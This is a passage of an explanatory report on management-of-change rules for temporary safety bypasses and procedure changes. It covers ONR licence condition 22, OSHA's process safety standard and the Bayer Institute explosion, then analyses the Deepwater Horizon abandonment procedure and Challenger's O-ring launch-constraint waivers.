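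The analysis lists recurring failings but doesn't give the number of companies that had each one. Its authors sell process-safety training and software, so they have a commercial interest in the problem. However, the analysis summarises the regulator's letters, and several of its findings match the Balmoral and Shearwater notices.

Where operators weren't following their management of change procedures, inspectors found that staff were "developing their own set of rules and work arounds". Other letters described shift handovers that had no procedure or one the crew didn't follow properly. On the gas platform, a poor handover could make even a well-written assessment ineffective, because the night crew might not know they had to patrol the module.

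The letters cited the 1995 regulations on fire, explosion and emergency response more than 260 times, and the 2015 safety case regulations just over 50 times. These counts cover every topic, so they don't show how HSE deals with impaired equipment. But they are consistent with the Balmoral notice, in which HSE objected to poor control of fire and explosion and apparently did not need to prove a material change.

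### Licence condition 22 at UK nuclear sites

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets the threshold for formal review according to how much harm a change could do if it were badly designed or carried out. Licence condition 22 requires nuclear sites to control any modification or experiment that may affect safety and to classify it by its safety significance. *LC22*, ONR's April 2026 guide for inspectors, counts repairs, operator workarounds and the planned defeat of interlocks as modifications, whether temporary or permanent. The guide describes four possible categories. The highest, 1/A, is for proposals that could substantially increase the radiological risk if badly designed or carried out, and these usually need ONR's prior approval. The lowest, 4/D, is for proposals that could not affect nuclear safety even if the site got them wrong. Sites should normally classify a modification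 by its unmitigated consequence, which means assuming that no safety system or person intervenes. If the gas platform used a similar scheme, each of the three temporary measures would probably go into a high category, because an uncontrolled fire could kill people in the accommodation however good the technician was. More senior and independent reviewers would then see all three, and one of them might notice that they depended on the same man. But those reviewers would also have to consider many modest changes. ONR accepts arrangements that give limited credit for proven safety systems that a modification clearly doesn't affect, but inspectors should check that those systems are demonstrably effective. Whoever assessed the deluge would therefore have to find out whether the detectors and the blowdown valve were working before relying on them.

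## Chemical plants and bypassed safety devices

A US chemical plant doesn't need a regulator's approval to switch off an alarm or run without a safety device, but it must first complete its own management of change review. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires this review in paragraph (l) of its process safety standard, 29 CFR 1910.119. A UK nuclear site, by contrast, usually needs its regulator's approval before it makes its riskiest modifications.

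The standard covers processes that involve more than set quantities of toxic, reactive or flammable chemicals. It exempts oil and gas drilling, so it would not have applied to the emailed instructions on the Macondo well. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule aimed at releases that could reach people outside the plant. That rule, *Management of change*, lists the same points for review.

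Paragraph (l) was in force on 13 August 2026, the date of the text in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. OSHA's instructions to its inspectors, *Process Safety Management (PSM) of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (2024), are newer than the rule and replaced an enforcement directive from 1994. According to AIHA (2024), an association of occupational hygienists, the new directive drops the old inspection checklist and sets out OSHA's existing policies as questions and answers.

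### What counts as a change

The employer must have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to facilities that affect a covered process. The rule exempts only a *replacement in kind*, meaning a replacement that satisfies the design specification.

In the summer of 2008, Bayer CropScience replaced a 25-year-old carbon-steel vessel at its insecticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, because corrosion had thinned the vessel's wall. A new carbon-steel vessel built to the original specification would have been a replacement in kind, which is exempt from management of change. Bayer chose stainless steel, with equivalent pressure and temperature limits, and put the new vessel through management of change, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011). This was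 correct because OSHA's guidance counts a change in materials of construction as a change to equipment, even if the new material is better.

Before making any change, the employer has to address:

1. the technical basis for it;
2. its effect on safety and health;
3. any modifications to operating procedures;
4. how long it needs to last;
5. who must authorise it.

The employer must also train the people affected before the changed process starts up, and update the operating procedures and technical records if the change makes them outdated.

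Paragraph (l) does not require the employer to send this review to OSHA or wait for an answer. A chemical plant's review is formal if the employer follows its own written procedure and the person named in it authorises the result, whereas a reactor's formal process determines whether the NRC has to approve a change. OSHA may not see the paperwork unless it inspects the plant. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found in 2011 that OSHA and EPA process safety inspections followed no regular schedule and often took place only after a serious accident or a complaint.

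### Temporary operation and disabled interlocks

An *interlock* is a device or piece of software that blocks an action until certain conditions are met. For example, it might keep a valve shut until a vessel is hot enough. An operator who bypasses the interlock can open the valve before then.

There is a strong but indirect case for treating a bypass as a change. The standard requires employers to document interlocks as safety systems and maintain them as controls. Bypassing an interlock doesn't replace it with anything, so the exemption for replacements in kind can't apply. Employers must also consider how long a change will last, which would make little sense if the rule covered only permanent changes.

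OSHA is more explicit in the standard's nonbinding Appendix C. There it defines change as all modifications to equipment, procedures, raw materials and processing conditions other than replacement in kind, and gives "changes in alarms and interlocks" as an example. OSHA warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes. It advises employers to set and monitor a time limit for each temporary change, and to use management of change to make sure staff restore the original condition afterwards.

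OSHA's letters and memos support this reading, though they don't address bypasses directly. In a letter about how long to keep change records, OSHA (2006) described a plant's original design as the basis for later changes. On that view, an employer should compare a bypass with the design, even if operators have used it for years. In a questionnaire for its voluntary protection programme, OSHA asks whether a site's process covers temporary as well as permanent changes.

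In *Management of Organizational Change*, Fairfax (2009) told OSHA's regional administrators how the rule applies to staffing and budget cuts. If a smaller maintenance budget forces a plant to test its equipment less often, the plant has changed a procedure and must review that change. By the same reasoning, a supervisor who tells a crew to run without an interlock has changed the operating procedure. Fairfax advised inspectors to consider a citation whenever an employer makes a change without establishing or implementing written procedures to manage it. But his memo doesn't mention bypasses, and OSHA's letters can't create new obligations.

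OSHA appears to have issued no letter specifically about a bypassed interlock. An industry guide, *Best Practices for Temporary Interlock Bypass* (2018), describes the subject as only "indirectly addressed" by paragraph (l). The engineering standard for automatic safety systems, ANSI/ISA-84.00.01, is clearer. As quoted in the handbook *Safety Instrumented Systems*, it requires a procedure to document, review and approve every change to such a system except a like-for-like replacement.

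### What remains unclear about shift instructions

Many interlocks come with a bypass switch. If the approved operating procedure tells an operator when to use the switch, he is probably using the equipment as its designers intended and hasn't changed anything. The standard requires operating procedures to cover temporary operations, so a plant can review a particular bypass once, write it into the procedure and use it many times. If the procedure doesn't mention the bypass, a shift instruction to use it adds a step that nobody has reviewed.

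The rule's requirements are less clear when a device breaks. A separate paragraph on equipment deficiencies lets an employer keep using defective equipment if the employer takes the "necessary means" to assure safe operation and makes the repair in a safe and timely manner. A supervisor whose level alarm has failed could rely on this paragraph when she assigns someone to watch the gauge. The standard doesn't specify whether she also needs a management of change review. The NRC settled the equivalent question for reactors in 1997 by separating the defect from the compensatory measure. OSHA's text doesn't separate the two, but an inspector could argue that watching the gauge is a new procedure, and paragraph (l) has no exemption for temporary procedures.

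The rule also lets the employer decide who may authorise a change, so a plant could let shift supervisors authorise some bypasses. A half-page shift order might then serve as the formal review, if it covered the five points and the plant's procedure allowed it. Most orders would not qualify because they give the instruction without the technical basis for the change or its effect on safety.

### The residue treater at Institute

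The vessel that Bayer replaced, called the residue treater, destroyed leftover methomyl so that the plant could burn the remaining liquid as boiler fuel. Methomyl is a highly toxic insecticide that gives off heat as it breaks down. The process was safe if methomyl flowed slowly into a large volume of solvent at about 135°C, which diluted it and broke it down quickly. In cooler solvent it would accumulate, and a large quantity could then react at once.

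Interlocks kept the feed valve shut unless the pressure was low enough, the solvent was hot enough and a pump was circulating it. But operators told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that the heater could reach only about 130°C. When the solvent was 5 to 10 degrees below the required temperature, some of them made a habit of bypassing the temperature interlock, opening the valve by hand and letting the reaction supply the remaining heat, because this had often worked before.

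On 28 August 2008, the plant was restarting the methomyl unit after a long shutdown, with the new vessel and a new computer control system. At about 4 a.m., an operator opened the feed valve by hand with the temperature interlock bypassed. This time nobody had filled the vessel with solvent and heated it, and it was nearly empty. The programmers working on the new control system had left the circulation interlock bypassed as well. Equipment faults upstream had also raised the concentration of methomyl in the feed from a typical level of about 22 per cent to as much as 40 per cent.

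Over the next 18 hours the vessel filled to about half. When an operator started the circulation pump that evening, the liquid was at only 60 to 65°C. The temperature soon began to rise. The heater's steam valve was shut and the heat was coming from the methomyl, but the control-room operator took the rise as a sign that the heater was working. At 10:33 p.m. the vessel exploded. The explosion killed two employees whom the control room had sent to investigate the rising pressure, and eight other people needed treatment for possible chemical exposure. Debris hit the shield around a nearby tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people at Bhopal in 1984, but did not damage the tank.

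### How the decision was made and recorded

Staff admitted that they had skipped the solvent run, but they couldn't say who had decided to feed methomyl into an empty, unheated vessel. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites no order or memo authorising the bypass, and nobody appears to have written the decision down.

Bypassing the plant's safety interlocks required a password that control-room operators weren't supposed to have. But supervisors commonly stayed logged in during start-ups so that operators could override devices they found troublesome. In effect, a supervisor had approved every bypass in advance without knowing what it was for.

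The crews also kept an electronic log, but nobody entered the missing solvent run in it. At the 6 a.m. handover, the night crew didn't tell the day crew that it had begun feeding the vessel. The day operator thought the vessel was empty and didn't take the sample the procedure required. The Board concluded that proper written and verbal handovers would most likely have prevented the accident.

An informal two-line note saying that the feed had started without solvent and with the interlock off might have prevented this accident. It would have been a poor substitute for a safety review, but it would have given the day crew 12 hours to notice the problem.

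### The reviews that Bayer missed

Bayer put the new vessel through management of change but did not review the bypass. The Board concluded that the new vessel played no part in the accident, but it listed "unevaluated temporary changes" among the contributing factors. It also noted that operating staff could change interlock settings without the safety reviews that the management of change programme required.

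In 2005, a Bayer team analysing the hazards of the process assumed that the temperature interlock would "function as intended", and so judged that the vessel needed no further protection against a runaway reaction. The team also noticed that operators could make unauthorised changes to the control program, but recommended nothing to stop them. After a fatal explosion in the same unit in 1993, under a previous owner, investigators had recommended that the procedures for bypassing interlocks be revised to cover temporary bypasses during start-up.

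A safety review just before start-up should have caught some of the equipment faults. Bayer recorded its review of the vessel on an eight-page form with boxes for "yes", "no" and "not applicable". The reviewers ticked "yes" when asked whether adequate operating procedures existed, although nobody had finished rewriting the procedures for the new control system.

An engineer reviewing the bypass might reasonably have allowed it in the usual case, when the vessel was full and only a few degrees too cool. But he would have had to ask how cool the vessel could safely be. The interlock protected the vessel at 60°C as well as at 130°C, and operators who switched it off to get past the last five degrees lost all of that protection. A sensible approval would have set a minimum temperature and required a full vessel, and either condition would have kept the valve shut on 28 August.

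### What the Board concluded about cause

The bypass is not among the five causes the Board formally listed: the inadequate review before start-up, poor training on the new control system, malfunctioning equipment, feeding the vessel before it was full and hot, and the excess methomyl that led to the runaway reaction.

In its report summary, the Board attributed the runaway reaction to departures from the written start-up procedure, "including bypassing critical safety devices". In its analysis of the hazard review, it found that bypassing the interlocks "directly resulted" in the reaction. *Pressure on production factored into fatal explosion*, an article in the trade publication Safety News Alert, called the override a principal cause.

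These accounts are compatible, because the temperature interlock was there to prevent the fourth cause on the list, feeding a cold and empty vessel. But because the list omits the bypass, a manager who reads only the five causes could conclude that the plant needed better training and equipment checks, and leave the supervisors' log-ins unchanged.

The Board also blamed Bayer's reorganisation of the unit. Between 2004 and 2007 the company removed first-line supervisors and introduced self-directed teams, and one of these teams decided to start the unit before it was ready. Managers were too remote to know that some operators bypassed the interlocks. Bayer had put the reorganisation through a management of change review, but the review did not adequately cover who would give technical help during an unusual start-up, and no technical adviser was on duty on the night shift.

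After the explosion, OSHA found 12 violations of the process safety standard and classed two of them as repeats.

### Would reviewing every bypass overload the system?

Plant managers object on practical grounds to treating every bypass as a change. Technicians bypass interlocks to test them, to replace sensors and to get through start-ups. If each bypass needs a full review, reviewers will see hundreds of nearly identical forms and begin to sign without reading. They will then approve a dangerous request along with the rest, and operators in a hurry will stop submitting requests.

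Some of what happened at Institute supports this, and more paperwork would probably not have helped the reviewers or operators there. Reviewers checked off work that nobody had done. The operating manual ran to more than 1,000 pages, and many operators told investigators they didn't rely on it.

One answer is to match the review to the risk, which OSHA's appendix already allows. If a change has a minor, well-understood effect, a checklist reviewed by an authorised person may be enough, provided the people affected hear about it. For a complex or significant design change, the appendix suggests a hazard evaluation with approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

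Grading reviews can save a lot of staff time. Suppose a plant bypasses interlocks 400 times a year, and a full review takes three people four hours. Reviewing every bypass in full would take 4,800 staff hours a year. If 350 of the bypasses are routine tests under a procedure the plant has already reviewed, 40 need a half-hour checklist and 10 need the full review, the total falls to 140 hours, plus the time to write and review the test procedure. These figures are invented, but grading would still help unless the proportions were very different.

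Grading works only if someone puts each bypass in the right group. Operators at Institute would probably have called theirs routine, since they had done it many times without harm. Classifying each bypass by its unmitigated consequence, as UK nuclear sites usually do with modifications, would avoid this problem. Bypassing the residue treater's interlock would have been in the top group however often operators did it, because the interlock guarded against an explosion.

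The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites a Bayer memo, written three weeks before the explosion, that listed 48 unresolved items from hazard analyses. Some corrective actions from a 2007 self-assessment were more than nine months overdue, including one to revise the unit's operating procedures. The 2005 hazard analysis covered 37 sections of the process in 12 days of meetings averaging six hours each. That left just under two hours per section, which the Board considered too little for such a complex unit. Across ten of its investigations, the Board found deficiencies in management of change in eight.

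This is evidence that reviews can be late and hurried, but it doesn't show that reviewing bypasses causes the problem. Bayer's backlog consisted of safety improvements it had already identified, and it built up while operators were bypassing interlocks without review. The ten investigations all followed accidents, so they are weak evidence of how well other plants manage changes. A backlog can also lead to a citation. Fairfax told inspectors to consider one when an employer has reviewed a change in response to a known hazard but has not taken the necessary safety actions in good time.

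A plant can also reduce the number of bypasses, which the objection assumes is fixed. If operators repeatedly have to bypass the same interlock at start-up, the equipment or the setting is probably wrong. At Institute, the heater couldn't reach the temperature that the interlock required. Bayer could have installed a stronger heater, or had engineers work out whether 130°C was safe and, if so, reset the interlock. Either change would have needed one management of change review, after which operators would have had no reason to bypass the interlock at the next start-up.

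## Deepwater Horizon and well instructions sent by email

Engineers at Macondo, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, changed the procedure for closing up the well at least four times in nine days. They did this mostly by email, which left a written record, unlike the decision to bypass the interlock at Bayer's plant in Institute. The last version was an email called an "Ops Note", which reached the rig on the morning of 20 April 2010. The well blew out that night, killing eleven men and causing the largest offshore oil spill in US history.

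The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling is the fullest account. BP designed the well and ran the project. Transocean owned the rig, the Deepwater Horizon, and employed its drilling crew. Halliburton supplied the cement. BP's engineers worked under the company's own management of change procedure.

### The barriers in the well

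The Deepwater Horizon had finished drilling, and BP wanted a cheaper rig to prepare the well for production later. The crew first had to carry out a *temporary abandonment*, which the US National Academies describe as the normal procedures for securing a well so that the rig can leave.

Until then, heavy drilling mud held back the oil and gas. It filled the well and the riser, the mile-long pipe between the seabed and the rig, and its weight pressed down harder than the oil and gas pushed up. At the bottom of the well, fresh cement was supposed to seal off the rock that contained the oil and gas. Before leaving, the crew would add a second seal higher up, called a surface plug. A blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, could shut the well in an emergency, but only if the crew noticed trouble in time.

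BP's final procedure had the crew replace the mud with seawater down to 8,367 feet below sea level, which was 3,300 feet below the seabed, before setting the surface plug. The mud weighed 14 pounds per gallon and the seawater 8.6. A fluid exerts 0.052 pounds per square inch (psi) for each foot of depth and each pound per gallon, so the swap removed this much pressure from the bottom of the well:

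0.052 × (14.0 − 8.6) × 8,367 ≈ 2,350 psi

The Ops Note gives the same figure. With that much pressure gone, the oil and gas pushed up harder than the remaining fluid pressed down. Until the crew set the plug, the bottom cement was the only physical barrier in the well.

That cement job had been difficult, with an unusually small volume of cement, and the crew had only one way to check it, the *negative pressure test*. They lowered the pressure inside the well and watched what happened. If the pressure then rose, or fluid flowed out, something was leaking in. The crew ran two other kinds of pressure test that day, but neither could detect a leak in the bottom cement. BP had also decided not to survey the cement with instruments, so the safety of everyone on board depended on a few people reading pressure gauges correctly.

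### How the plug came to be so deep

BP arrived at this sequence through a series of small decisions. The first was about a lockdown sleeve, which holds the top of the well's steel lining in place during production. BP's drilling engineers had planned to have the next rig install it, but Merrick Kelley, who led BP's subsea team, pointed out that the Deepwater Horizon could do it 5.5 days faster, saving more than $2 million.

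The engineers then decided to fit the sleeve last, so other work wouldn't damage it. Fitting it required 100,000 pounds of downward force, which they planned to get by hanging about 3,000 feet of pipe beneath it. The plug therefore had to go deeper than the pipe. They also believed cement set better in seawater than in mud, so the mud had to come out before the plug went in.

Each step had a reason, and some had a safety benefit. Fitting the sleeve early, for instance, protects the lining against being pushed upward. But BP could have departed from this sequence at several points. On two other wells it had used drill collars, a heavier kind of pipe, and set the plug only 1,500 or 1,600 feet below the seabed. Drill collars were on the Deepwater Horizon by 17 April.

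### From the first draft to the Ops Note

Brian Morel, a drilling engineer who had joined BP full time after graduating in 2005, wrote most of the procedure. He started in earnest on 12 April, after one of BP's well site leaders (the company's representatives on the rig) complained by email that they were "in the dark".

| Date | Form and author | Order of the main steps | Negative pressure test |
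|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April | Draft well plan, emailed by Morel | Fit sleeve in mud, then set plug 933 feet below the seabed in seawater | None |
| 14 April | Email from Morel | Set plug 3,300 feet below the seabed in mud, then fit sleeve | After the plug |
| 15 April | Revised well plan by Morel, approved by two team leaders | Replace mud with seawater, set deep plug, fit sleeve | Before replacing the mud in the well |
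| 16 April | Permit application by Morel and a senior engineer, Mark Hafle | As on 15 April | Timing unclear |
| 20 April, 10:43 a.m. | Ops Note, emailed by Morel | As on 15 April | Midway through replacing the mud |

The emails served as a kind of review. Ronnie Sepulvado, a well site leader, noticed that the first draft had no negative pressure test, and Morel added one. On 15 April Morel asked his colleagues whether anyone had a problem with replacing the mud before setting the deep plug. Hafle answered, "Seems ok to me." John Guide, the onshore leader of BP's wells team, later said that they never discussed the risk of such a deep plug.

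The test changed again because the planned version would not have lowered the pressure enough. The crew would have filled a narrow side pipe with light oil to imitate the loss of mud. Morel estimated that the real pressure at the bottom would end up about 360 psi lower than in that test, so the test would have reproduced only about 1,990 psi of the 2,350 psi drop. According to the National Commission's investigators, the engineers decided to run two tests, one with oil and one after removing mud from the well. Guide denied that there was ever a plan for two.

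*Appendix G*, a set of test procedures collected by the current US offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), includes an 18 April email on the subject from Morel to Guide. The question was still open at 7:30 a.m. on 20 April, when the crew phoned Guide to ask how to run the test. He chose a single test, to be done midway through replacing the mud.

The crew first saw the result at an 11 a.m. meeting. The Ops Note didn't explain how to run the test, and none of the onshore team's procedures gave the pressures to expect at the start. BSEE also lists a second Ops Note from 3:36 p.m., about half an hour after the crew began preparing for the test.

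Guide told investigators that such notes didn't flag changes to the well plan. A well site leader had to compare each note with earlier emails to find out what had changed.

### What BP's management of change covered

BP reviewed its wells thoroughly before drilling. A team from outside the project had to examine the plan before work could begin. Once drilling started, the project team largely decided for itself whether to analyse a risk formally.

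Management of change still applied during drilling, but the National Commission's investigators concluded that it covered only departures from the approved well plan, not procedures such as temporary abandonment. BP's drilling programme of January 2010 contained no abandonment procedure, so on that reading Morel could rewrite the procedure repeatedly without departing from the plan. After the Deepwater Horizon took over the well in February, BP used management of change for only three decisions: a change in the size of one section of lining, an early stop to drilling, and the design of the final section of lining.

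Two BP documents cited in the investigators' endnotes support a wider reading. The company's drilling manual said that temporary or permanent changes to procedures "should be made using the management of change process". The stricter procedure for fitting the Macondo sleeve required staff to complete that process before making any procedural change. This is difficult to reconcile with statements by Guide and his manager, David Sims, that changes to the sleeve procedure would not generally need the process. However, the sleeve procedure governed only how to fit the sleeve and didn't clearly extend to the pressure test or the plug.

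The abandonment changes didn't go through the process, whatever the documents required. Gregg Walz, who led the drilling engineers, said there was "no structured approval process" and that staff made changes by email and in conversation. Murry Sepulvado, another well site leader, said it wasn't unusual to get emails like the Ops Note without a formal risk assessment.

### What the regulator saw

BP needed permission for the deep plug from the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which then regulated offshore drilling. MMS required the top of the plug to be no more than 1,000 feet below the seabed. BP asked for 3,000 feet, explained why in about 40 words, and attached a short numbered list of steps. MMS approved the request in less than 90 minutes.

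An MMS official could allow a departure from the rules only if the alternative was at least as safe. The official who approved this one spoke to BP first and thought it was good to fit the sleeve early, but he admitted he had no training or expertise in how to do it. The National Commission's investigators found that MMS had not considered whether one barrier was enough, how far the pressure would fall, or whether BP could fit the sleeve without such a deep plug. The district office had one drilling engineer to review several hundred permits a year.

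MMS concentrated on the depth of the plug, which mattered less than the order of the steps. By the same arithmetic as before, the extra 2,000 feet accounted for about 560 of the 2,350 psi. If BP had obeyed the depth rule but still replaced the mud before setting the plug, the crew would have removed nearly 1,800 psi with only the bottom cement in place. MMS had no rule about the order of the steps and didn't require a negative pressure test.

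MMS never saw the Ops Note. BP's engineers knew that its test differed from the one in the permit, but they considered it more rigorous and decided that they didn't need to tell the regulator. In 2006, however, BP had asked MMS to approve a similar change on another well. The new test did reproduce the full drop in pressure, but it also required the crew to pump a large amount of fluid through the well beforehand, which created new ways for the test to go wrong.

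Hafle, who had been on vacation when the team settled the final version, noticed the difference that afternoon and phoned the rig. Bob Kaluza, the well site leader on duty, woke Morel, who was visiting the rig. Morel explained that the onshore team had decided to "deviate" from the permit, and the work went ahead.

### The test on 20 April

To keep the seawater and mud apart, the crew pumped in 454 barrels of a thick fluid, more than twice the usual amount. BP had made it from leftover material designed to plug cracks in rock. By using the material this way, BP could discharge it overboard instead of sending it ashore as hazardous waste. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever used or tested it for this purpose, and BP did no risk analysis.

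From about 5 p.m. the crew released the pressure in the drill pipe three times, and each time it rose again, the last time to 1,400 psi. Everyone involved now agrees that this meant oil and gas were getting past the cement. According to BP's witnesses, an experienced Transocean supervisor blamed the pressure on a "bladder effect", in which mud in the riser pressed on a rubber seal and raised the pressure below. Experts told investigators that no such effect exists.

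Don Vidrine, the well site leader taking over from Kaluza, had the crew repeat the test on the kill line, a separate pipe to the blowout preventer. The kill line showed no pressure for 30 minutes, possibly because the thick fluid had clogged it. The drill pipe still read 1,400 psi. The group accepted the kill line result, and the crew began removing the rest of the mud.

### Cause and process

The National Commission's investigators found that the root technical cause was the failure of the bottom cement. They also found that BP's abandonment procedure had increased the risk of that failure by removing so much pressure before adding another barrier, and that the misread test was a major contributing factor. The National Academies treated the decision to proceed despite the test results as central to the accident. Moritis (2011), in *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout*,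 reported that the commission counted the abandonment procedure among the immediate causes but said the root cause was a failure of management by the three companies.

Investigators found no evidence that BP had formally assessed the risk of any of the late changes or of the finished procedure as a whole. On 17 April, Guide warned Sims by email that last-minute changes had brought the well site leaders to their "wits end". Sims replied that they had to accept some of this, and nobody stopped work to give the planners time to catch up.

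The procedure's contents clearly contributed to the accident, but it is harder to show that the missing review did. The investigators thought that better management would "almost certainly" have prevented the blowout, but better management covers much more than a review of the Ops Note. They also thought it was impossible to know whether the late changes to the test contributed.

### Whether a formal review would have helped

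A competent reviewer could have suggested several safer options. BP's engineers already knew how to set extra plugs, leave heavier mud in the well or use drill collars. The crew could also have closed the blowout preventer before removing the mud, so that closing it did not depend on someone noticing a leak. Some of these options would have taken extra time, but none needed new technology.

People from outside the immediate group also tended to see problems quickly. Hafle found the conflict with the permit when he read the Ops Note. Pat O'Bryan, a senior BP manager, replied with several lines of question marks when he received Kaluza's explanation of the bladder effect after the accident. O'Bryan had been on the rig during the test, but nobody had asked him about it.

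Transocean had an even more direct warning. In December 2009, one of its crews was replacing the fluid in a North Sea well with seawater when gas entered the well. The only barrier had passed a negative pressure test. Transocean circulated a detailed advisory about the incident on 14 April 2010, but only to its North Sea staff. A formal review that included Transocean might have brought the incident to BP's attention.

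MMS reviewed part of the plan and approved it, which is the best evidence that formal review might not have helped. BP's internal process might have done no better. The project's risk register, its list of things that might go wrong, covered effects on time and cost but not safety. BP put the design of the final lining through management of change, but nobody at BP properly examined Halliburton's February test results, which showed that the cement mixture was unstable.

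Timing is another difficulty, because a review on 15 April would have approved a different test from the one the crew ran five days later. To be useful, the review would have had to block later changes or be repeated after each one. The test BP finally chose did detect the leak. To prevent the accident without adding a barrier, a reviewer would have had to set a pass criterion in advance, such as no rise in drill-pipe pressure, and require the crew to call shore if the well did not meet it.

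A review of the whole sequence by engineers who knew deepwater wells would probably have led to at least one of these safeguards, while another quick approval of the plug's depth probably wouldn't have.

### US offshore rules after 2010

The regulator soon closed the most obvious gap with an interim rule, 30 CFR 250.423(c), which required negative pressure tests on the kind of lining used at the bottom of Macondo. Operators had to submit their test procedures and pass criteria with the permit application, and had to record the results. The rule let operators decide how to run and interpret the test.

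The interim rules also required operators to get approval before replacing heavy mud with a lighter fluid that would leave the pressure in the well too low to hold back oil and gas. Operators had to submit a detailed, step-by-step written procedure covering the barriers, the tests on them, the use of the blowout preventer and how the crew would monitor the flow. The short list BP sent on 16 April would not have met that requirement.

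In October 2010 the government adopted a broader rule on safety and environmental management systems (SEMS). Its section on management of change, 30 CFR 250.1912, resembles OSHA's requirement for chemical plants. Both cover changes to operating procedures and leave the review to the operator, but the SEMS section as adopted also covers changes in personnel and operating conditions.

Under these rules, an engineer who emailed a new test sequence on the day of the job would probably be changing an operating procedure, and the operator would have to review the change first. An operator might still argue, as BP's managers did about the sleeve, that changing the steps for one well is ordinary planning. That argument is weaker if the permit already sets out the steps in detail. The Macondo permit was so brief that Guide, Walz and Ronnie Sepulvado later gave investigators or the official inquiry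 three different readings of when it required the test.

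## The Space Shuttle and waivers of flight constraints

NASA, the US space agency, could launch the Space Shuttle on its own authority. It set the limits for flight, judged when a fault exceeded them and decided whether to fly anyway. BP had to ask a regulator before setting its plug so deep at Macondo, and a reactor owner might have needed the NRC's approval for a similar decision. NASA lost Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003, each with a crew of seven. Both times the cause was a fault that staff had seen on many earlier flights and formally accepted.

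### The booster seals

Two solid-fuel boosters helped launch the Shuttle. Morton Thiokol built their motors in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. Each motor came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. The second ring was a backup, and the designers expected no hot gas to touch either one.

In 1986 the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that Marshall's engineers had doubted the backup ring since the 1970s. Tests in 1977 showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure, which could keep the backup ring from fitting tightly. In December 1982 Marshall reclassified the joint as one where a single failure could destroy the Shuttle.

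NASA required most flight systems to survive a single failure, so the joint now needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, an official at headquarters, signed it on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two other officials told investigators that NASA approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead, but Weeks denied this. Several managers still believed that the second ring would work unless the parts fitted together unusually badly. The waiver didn't mention this belief, but Thiokol and Marshall went on relying on the second ring.

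### A launch constraint and six waivers

In June 1985, Thiokol took apart a booster that had flown in April. The first O-ring in the nozzle joint had never sealed, and hot gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches and the second ring by 0.032 inches. Marshall had been using a predicted maximum erosion of 0.090 inches, which assumed that the first ring sealed.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded in July by placing a *launch constraint* on the Shuttle. Under Marshall's 1980 definition, a problem this serious was a constraint on launching until staff had resolved it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the flight in question.

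Mulloy then waived the constraint for each of the next six flights. He told the Commission that a constraint meant presenting data on whether the latest damage was within NASA's experience and whether the earlier analysis still held. That test is much easier to pass than the one in the 1980 definition. Heat or hot gas reached the nozzle O-rings on five of those six flights, so staff could hardly have concluded beforehand that the problem would not occur.

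For 51F, the first of the six flights, the problem report described the damage as "not considered a constraint". According to testimony before the Commission, the report's reason was that a leak check at 100 psi confirmed that the second ring was seated. Mulloy made a broader argument about the first ring. Putty in the joint could hide a bad seal during a check at 100 psi, so Marshall raised the pressure to 200 psi on later nozzle joints.

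The stronger check forced air through the joint and left holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the O-rings. Nozzle O-rings were damaged on 12 per cent of flights when the check used 50 psi, 56 per cent at 100 psi and 88 per cent at 200 psi. Mulloy knew about the holes. He may still have been right to prefer the higher pressure, since a ring that never seals is worse than one that erodes a little, but the waivers gave senior managers no chance to weigh the two risks.

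Before each launch, NASA held a *flight readiness review*, a series of meetings in which the contractor certified its equipment to Marshall, Marshall reported to the Shuttle programme office in Houston, and the programme office reported to headquarters. NASA's rules required Marshall to tell the programme office about launch constraints. But Arnold Aldrich, who ran that office, and Jesse Moore, the headquarters official in charge of space flight, did not know about this constraint or its waivers. The Commission found no mention of the constraint or the waivers in any briefing document for the reviews.

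Headquarters did know about the damage itself. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall gave officials there a detailed history of it and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission thought this briefing contained enough information to require corrective action before the next flight. Better reporting of the constraint might therefore not have been enough, although it would have shown that Marshall's own rules required a decision.

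In December, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problems in its tracking system while engineers were still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, said he did so "because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he rejected the request, but staff mistakenly marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986. Challenger launched five days later with no record of a waiver, because the system no longer listed the problem as open.

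### The teleconference on 27 January 1986

The formal review for Challenger's last flight was already complete, and Thiokol and Marshall had certified the boosters without mentioning the O-rings. Then the forecast for launch morning fell to about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers asked for a delay because the coldest earlier launch, with O-rings at 53°F, had produced the worst leakage of hot gas past the first ring.

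The Commission reconstructed the teleconference that followed between Utah, Marshall and the launch site in Florida. Thiokol faxed its charts, some of them handwritten. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that a cold ring would be stiffer and slower to seal. He compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

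Mulloy challenged the recommendation, pointing out that a flight in October had leaked hot gas at 75°F, so cold was not the only cause. He also objected to Thiokol setting a new temperature limit the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's reasoning but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Thiokol's staff left the line for about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued again for a delay, and Boisjoly later recalled that no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision. One of them, Joseph Kilminster, read Thiokol's new recommendation from a notepad and later faxed a signed version.

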